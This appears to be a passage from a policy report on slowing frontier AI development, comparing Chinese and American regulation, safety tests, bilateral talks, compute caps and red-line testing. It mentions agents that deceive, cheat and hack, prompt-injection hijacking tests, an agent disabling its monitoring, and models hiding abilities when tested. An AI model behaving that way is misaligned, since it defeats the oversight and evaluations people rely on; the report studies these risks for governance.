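These figures are illustrative. They are based on the AI Futures Project's pessimistic scenario and assume that all danger ends when the first country finishes its development, since it might, for example, use a safe and very capable system to protect everyone else. Gan also tested the opposite assumption, that each country remains dangerous until it finishes its own development. Under that assumption, a mutual pause of 24 months leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, compared with 7% under the first.

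The value of correcting only the leaders therefore depends heavily on what they can do with a safe system. If it can find and repair software flaws faster than a follower's system can exploit them, correcting the leaders could remove most of the risk from hacking. If it can't protect people from other developers' systems, correcting the leaders removes the danger for only 8 to 16 months, until the followers' systems pose it again.

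### Preparing defences during a delay

Even a temporary gain can be worth having if people use it. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to show the behaviour that now worries researchers. The agents of 2026 deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers can now study that behaviour.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much the time might help. In the model, eight months of safety research at the usual rate halve the danger at every later level of capability, and 16 months cut it to a quarter. Gan chose the rate to match a target from the AI Futures Project, so these figures depend on research going about as well as that group supposes.

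The benefit also depends on the kind of defence. Repairing software and protecting power grids or laboratories helps against a dangerous system from any developer. A better method for training AI systems to follow their developers' intentions reduces the danger only from systems trained with it. Publishing such methods would help, because Chinese developers could adopt them for free, but some might not if the methods made their models slower or less capable.

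Supporters of a delay sometimes overlook that chips keep accumulating while development is paused. Progress is then faster when it restarts, which leaves researchers less time at each new level of capability. Some of the time gained before the most dangerous stage could then be lost during it. The problem is smaller if development slows instead of stopping, because developers and regulators learn about each new level as they reach it.

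### Can a partial regime last?

Followers who make any progress of their own will eventually pass leaders who have stopped. Supporters of an international agreement therefore conclude that only mutual restraint can last. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

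Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, adds that China won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib therefore wants the United States to be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. Western-only restraint would make such a deal harder to reach if Beijing concluded that it could benefit from an American slowdown without conceding anything.

Critics of the employees' statement called it naive about China, and some asked why an industry that could stop by itself needed Washington's help. Even with an agreement to pause, a follower could catch up by cheating. In Gan's main example, a follower that secretly broke a mutual pause at the start would need 12 months to catch up, but one that broke it after two years would need less than six, because both countries would have kept accumulating chips. The shorter warning would require closer monitoring,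 and after about 19 months the burden of that monitoring would outweigh the agreement's value to the two countries.

Waiting for an agreement is also risky, because the leading developers could build a dangerous system before negotiators finish. Audits and short delays can begin without Beijing's consent. Anthropic has already started working with embedded evaluators, and if an inspection method works in an American laboratory, negotiators could propose it knowing it had been tested.

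## What could bind the Chinese developers

If only the leading Western developers slow down, the slowdown can last only until Chinese developers catch up. A longer one requires the Chinese government to restrain its own developers. It can stop a training run at Moonshot or Alibaba, and it already requires tests before companies offer AI services to the public. Most of those tests concern the content that models produce. Chinese policy documents also discuss the risk of AI systems escaping human control, but the binding rules barely address it.

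### One government, many agencies

The Chinese authorities can act quickly against a single company. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. In 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content, punished two ByteDance apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, for breaking labelling rules (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*). Companies also act before anyone orders them to. Some major platforms suspended their human-like role-play characters while they worked out how to comply with new rules, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

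Getting the authorities to agree among themselves is harder. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists at least eight Chinese bodies with a part in AI policy, among them the CAC, the industry, science and foreign ministries, the security services and the army. Companies also influence policy. Carnegie Endowment (2024) traced China's rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media to mid-level officials, academics, technologists, journalists and policy researchers at the technology platforms. Authority is also divided in the United States, where Asia Society finds that no institution clearly controls model testing, release decisions or talks with China about reducing risk.

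Whether a dozen companies count as one actor therefore depends on the task. China's top leadership could sign a treaty over any ministry's objections, but inspectors would still have to check each company's chips and training runs. The government may also know less about that training than outsiders assume, because its main registration rules cover services that companies launch, not models they keep in-house.

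### Tests before public release

Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to assess the service's security and register it with the CAC. Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, the company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, of which it must refuse at least 95%, and at least 500 that it should answer, of which it may refuse no more than 5%.

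The 31 risks start with violations of "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringements of people's rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. None involves a system escaping its developer's control. This fits the analysis by Carnegie Endowment (2023), which identified control of information as a central goal of China's AI rules from 2021 to 2023. A newer state-led safety benchmark also covers everyday faults, including data leaks and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

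The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. A Chinese developer could therefore run a dangerous system internally for months without registering it. In the US, Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it.

Even so, registration is compulsory in China, whereas the American federal testing process that began with an executive order in June 2026 is voluntary, as Asia Society notes. The CAC could add tests for hacking or weapons-related abilities to a procedure that every large Chinese developer already follows. It would need testers with the right skills, and to catch the most dangerous systems in time, it would have to test them at first internal use rather than at public release.

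### Where loss of control appears

China's national AI Safety Governance Framework addresses catastrophic risk, but it is guidance that companies have no legal duty to follow. The first version, from September 2024, warns that future AI systems might acquire outside resources, copy themselves, seek power and compete with humans for control. This is close to the danger Carlsmith described. A 2025 version developed this warning, according to *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), and Mills reports that version 3.0, from September 2026, also covers AI agents and open-source models.

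The amended Cybersecurity Law has the opposite weakness, because it is binding but requires little of AI companies. Article 20, which the legislature added in October 2025, commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical guidelines and strengthening the monitoring and assessment of risks. *AI Safety in China #23*, by the Beijing AI safety company Concordia AI, notes that the article is in a chapter on general state actions. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* finds no detailed duties for companies in the article, but considers it a legal basis for later rules. The legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026 include a comprehensive AI law, but there is no official draft.

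| Measure | Force | Main concern | Bearing on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and testing of public services, 2023 | Binding | Content and social stability | Little |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026 | Guidance | Wide range, including loss of control | Direct, but without penalties |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20, in force January 2026 | Binding on the state | Research support, ethics and oversight | A basis for later rules |
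| Ethics review measures, April 2026 | Trial rules | Ethics of AI research | Possible, through review inside each institution |
| Export controls, proposed October 2026 | Draft, with some registration duties already in force | National security and key technologies | Some, through malicious software and model transfers |

The industry ministry and nine other agencies issued the ethics measures. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* says they continue a system that relies mainly on institutions to review their own work. These reviews happen during research, the right stage to catch a dangerous project, but a company racing to release a flagship model is a poor judge of whether to delay it.

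More detailed standards may follow. The national standards committee for cybersecurity has an AI safety group, which first met on 31 March 2026. The group's chair, Zhou Bowen, directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou asked the group to anticipate frontier risks, and that the committee's priorities for 2026 include the safety of agents. China has turned guidance into firmer rules before, as when the technical standard for testing public services became a national standard in 2025. But officials have far less experience judging whether a model could evade its operators than judging political content, which they have done for years.

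### Export controls on models

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover running models with restricted technology overseas, but not foreign customers' use of a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface. One stated aim is to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves, so the draft would be one of the few binding Chinese measures to name a danger that could become catastrophic.

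According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would also protect secrets by banning exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. These provisions would keep valuable technology in China but would not make it safer there.

The controls would exempt technology already public through open-source releases, so they would not apply to Kimi K3's published weights. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The authorities have considered going further, and in July they discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Trivium China suggested that the talks could change how Chinese companies release weights, and said the government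 was weighing the competitiveness of the country's models against the security risk.

If Beijing stopped developers from releasing weights, it would keep the power to have a dangerous model switched off, but there would be less outside scrutiny. Foreign testers such as CAISI rely on downloads, and The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese developers promote open weights partly because security teams can inspect and modify them. For the most capable systems, being able to switch them off probably matters more than outside scrutiny.

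### What the developers promise and publish

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed industry commitments to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and be more open about their work. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was missing from a second round in 2025. It also found that no Chinese signatory of the international Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though it described compliance elsewhere as patchy too.

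The most detailed Chinese safety plan is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, published with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A model in the green zone needs only routine precautions. Crossing a yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards, while crossing a red line means the risk is intolerable and development or deployment should stop. The dangers it covers include hacking, biological weapons, deception, self-replication and AI research that escapes human control.

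When the laboratory applied the framework to models of the time, none crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuading and manipulating people, and some reasoning models were in it for self-replication or deception. Those models are now more than a year old. In July 2026, Concordia AI announced that several models had crossed a key threshold on its own monitoring platform (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*). The framework doesn't bind Moonshot or any other company, but it gives Chinese regulators a local template for a rule with a stopping point.

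The companies publish much more about their models' abilities than about their dangers. According to CAISI, Z.ai gave no results for hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to attack when it released GLM-5.2. Moonshot's results for Kimi K3 also left out hacking. But DeepSeek's September 2025 paper on R1 in the journal *Nature* did include a safety assessment, which rated the model's own safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's, and higher once DeepSeek added its filters. Moonshot also weakened the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights.

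The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies' safety practices. In December 2025 it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, the highest grade awarded. Z.ai and DeepSeek each got a D, up from an F five months earlier, and Alibaba got a D−. The American companies xAI and Meta also got a D, so weak safety practice was not limited to China. The grades depend heavily on what a company discloses, so some of Z.ai and DeepSeek's improvement may reflect fuller disclosure rather than safer practice.

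### CAISI's safeguard tests, and whether to trust them

Tests of the models' behaviour gave similar results. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 came between the other Chinese models and the American ones, both on sensitive biological questions and in resisting trickery. CAISI tried 31 publicly known ways of hijacking an agent, such as hiding instructions in an email it has to read, and none worked on GLM-5.2. Automated attacks designed for the model needed more attempts than those against other open-weight models, but fewer than those against the American ones.

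These results suggest improvement, although they compare different companies' models rather than one company's models over time. Progress is also uneven. GLM-5.2 had never refused to help build working attacks on software, and a month later, in the test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

A reader in Beijing could object that CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which also administers the chip controls. The department has an interest in showing that Chinese models are inferior and unsafe. CAISI wrote the safeguard questions and keeps them private. The comparison was also uneven, because CAISI tested American models with their developers' filters but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights, without any filters that Z.ai may use on its own service. CAISI acknowledges that tests of that service might give different results.

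The uneven comparison is less of a problem because a criminal would also download the weights. CAISI has also published results that favour Z.ai, including the failed hijackings, which it could have left out if it were set on discrediting Chinese models. Britain's participation in the Kimi K3 test makes the findings slightly more credible, though Britain is an American ally. The findings are probably right about the direction of the difference, but its size is uncertain. A Chinese institute could check the size by testing the same weights with its own questions.

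### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments talked about AI more often in 2026 than in any earlier year, and agreed on little that would limit a developer.

| Date and place | Agreed | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | To hold a government dialogue on AI | What it would cover |
| July, Chengdu | Nothing concrete | Washington's complaints about distillation |
| September, United States | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | What counts as an incident |
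| 19 November, Shenzhen | Human involvement in major military decisions, by the American account | How it would work; chips and export controls |

Trump and Xi agreed to the AI dialogue during Trump's visit to China, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September as part of trade talks. Trade officials can link AI to tariffs and chips, which may help a bargain, but they are less suited to deciding when a model is too dangerous to train.

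During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the leaders set up a regular dialogue on what both now call "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an incident. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. A definition that narrow could leave out the early warnings that matter most, such as an agent that disables its monitoring inside a laboratory but does no damage. The channel also only carries news of a failure and does not oblige either government to act on it.

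When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports Xi's call for AI to remain under human control but mentions no agreement on military AI. In any case, the agreement would restrict armies and would not affect what Moonshot or Anthropic can train.

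The leaders disagreed more about regulation. At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had written in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that chips and export controls also remained in dispute. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

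China prefers international bodies that it helps to design. In July 2026 it founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai with 28 other countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists its aims as cooperation, global governance and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", but mentions no power to inspect or restrain developers. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an attempt to shape the rules outside the United Nations. WAICO can't limit the leading developers without the United States, so it offers China influence over other countries' rules more than a way to slow frontier development. Chinese experts have also suggested a wider forum, in a report at the World Internet Conference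 in November 2025 that proposed a UN-centred framework for frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

### Who gains from which limit

Both governments say that humans must keep control of AI, but they could disagree about almost any specific limit, because each kind would affect the leader and the follower differently. Suppose the leader is 7 points ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index and both sides gain 14 points a year. The follower is then six months behind.

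| Limit on both sides | Effect on the gap | Who is likely to prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop immediately | Stays at 7 points for as long as the limit lasts | Leader |
| Both advance at half speed | Stays at 7 points, but the lag doubles to 12 months | Leader |
| Both stop at a ceiling 14 points above the leader | Disappears about 18 months from now | Follower |
| Neither may use more computing power per training run than the follower does now | Shrinks, because the leader loses the benefit of larger runs | Follower |

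Under the ceiling, the gap takes 18 months to close because the follower has 21 points to gain. It would take longer if the follower depended on copying, but the follower would still end up level with a country it might never have caught in an open race. A government in second place thus has good reason to welcome a ceiling and refuse an immediate halt, although both would stop dangerous development.

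The leader's preferences depend on how secure its lead looks. After Shenzhen, Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their technological lead. According to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026), in July, when Kimi K3 seemed to have cut the lead to weeks, Washington was debating three questions, none of them about a mutual limit: access to American models, restrictions on Chinese ones, and how to spread American technology abroad.

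A smaller gap may still make the leader more willing to talk. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators say Washington sought the September talks because it feared losing its lead. That explanation flatters Beijing, and there are others. Trump and Xi had already agreed in May, two months before Kimi K3, to hold a dialogue. Former American officials argue that talks give Washington useful information about China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*), which would be a reason to talk whatever the size of the gap. Beijing has its own worry, because the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos showed what a closed American model could do to Chinese networks.

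Expectations about the future may be a bigger obstacle to a deal than the present gap. A government that expects to be stronger in two years will prefer to negotiate then. Bessent thinks China's own chip technology is probably many years behind, which implies that American controls will keep widening the US lead. Asia Times found a consensus among Chinese commentators that more controls will push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If each government expects its position to improve, both will put off a deal that would make them safer. Clear measurements of the lag and of Chinese chip production would help by showing that at least one government is wrong.

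### A cap on the size of training runs

One detailed proposal is a November 2025 draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that thinks superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². Countries would move every cluster of more than 16 top-end chips (Nvidia H100s or their equivalent) into registered facilities open to inspection.

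At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10²³ operations a year, so an unregistered cluster of that size would need five years to reach the cap. Training DeepSeek's R1 took four times as much computing power as the cap allows, and Kimi K3.1 Pro probably took about thirty times as much. Existing models could stay in use, but neither country could train a successor in the usual way.

Inspectors would have to confirm what the registered chips are doing. A 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, describes a method that does not require them to watch everything:

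1. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the stored fingerprints and ask the developer which run they belong to.
4. They repeat a small part of that run to see whether it produces the recorded weights.

If a hidden run uses a share *f* of the registered chips and inspectors examine *n* of them, their chance of finding at least one chip from that run is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a run on 1% of the chips, 300 samples give a 95% chance. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on how many chips the country has, so the method is practical even for very large data centres. It requires chips that can save such fingerprints reliably, and owners who can't tamper with them.

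The main doubt is about unregistered chips. About 760 H200s could reach the cap in less than six weeks, and sampling the registered chips would never find them. Nvidia's sales records would help trace American chips, but smuggling has already hidden some of them, and outsiders don't know how many chips Huawei makes. Inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories, and China would surely want the same in return. Better methods would also weaken the cap. If they keep tripling what each operation achieves every year, 10²⁴ operations will do the work of 2.7 × 10²⁵ after three years, which is more than GPT-4 needed. The draft therefore also restricts some AI research, which is much harder to inspect than a building full of chips.

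### Red lines and shared tests

A second approach limits what a system can do. In July 2025 leading Chinese and foreign scientists signed the "Shanghai Consensus", which calls for red lines in AI development (Concordia AI's *Special Edition*). A March 2024 meeting in the same series, held in Beijing, had proposed red lines against systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their developers.

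Both countries could turn these lines into tests. An American and a Chinese institute would agree on a set of tasks, each would test its own country's strongest models, and observers from the other side would repeat a sample of the tests. Zhou Bowen has already asked the Chinese standards group to explore having countries accept each other's test results. The tests could start from Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red zones. A yellow result would trigger a report through the new incident channel, and a red result would stop further training.

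The simulated company network that UK AISI and CAISI used to test Kimi K3 shows how such a line might work. Suppose the two countries drew it at completing the attack in more than half of attempts. The strongest American models, which succeeded six and seven times out of ten, would be over the line, while Kimi K3, which succeeded once, could continue. This is the ceiling from the table above, set at a level the leader has already passed. Washington would reject it unless the line were higher or exempted existing models.

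Tests also come late, because they can only measure a system that already exists, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. The largest difficulty is access to models that companies have not released. American testers can download the weights that Z.ai and Moonshot publish, but Chinese testers have no such access to Claude or GPT-6. Beijing would have no reason to accept red lines that only Washington could check. To check them itself, it would need supervised access to the internal models of companies that accuse Chinese developers of copying their work.
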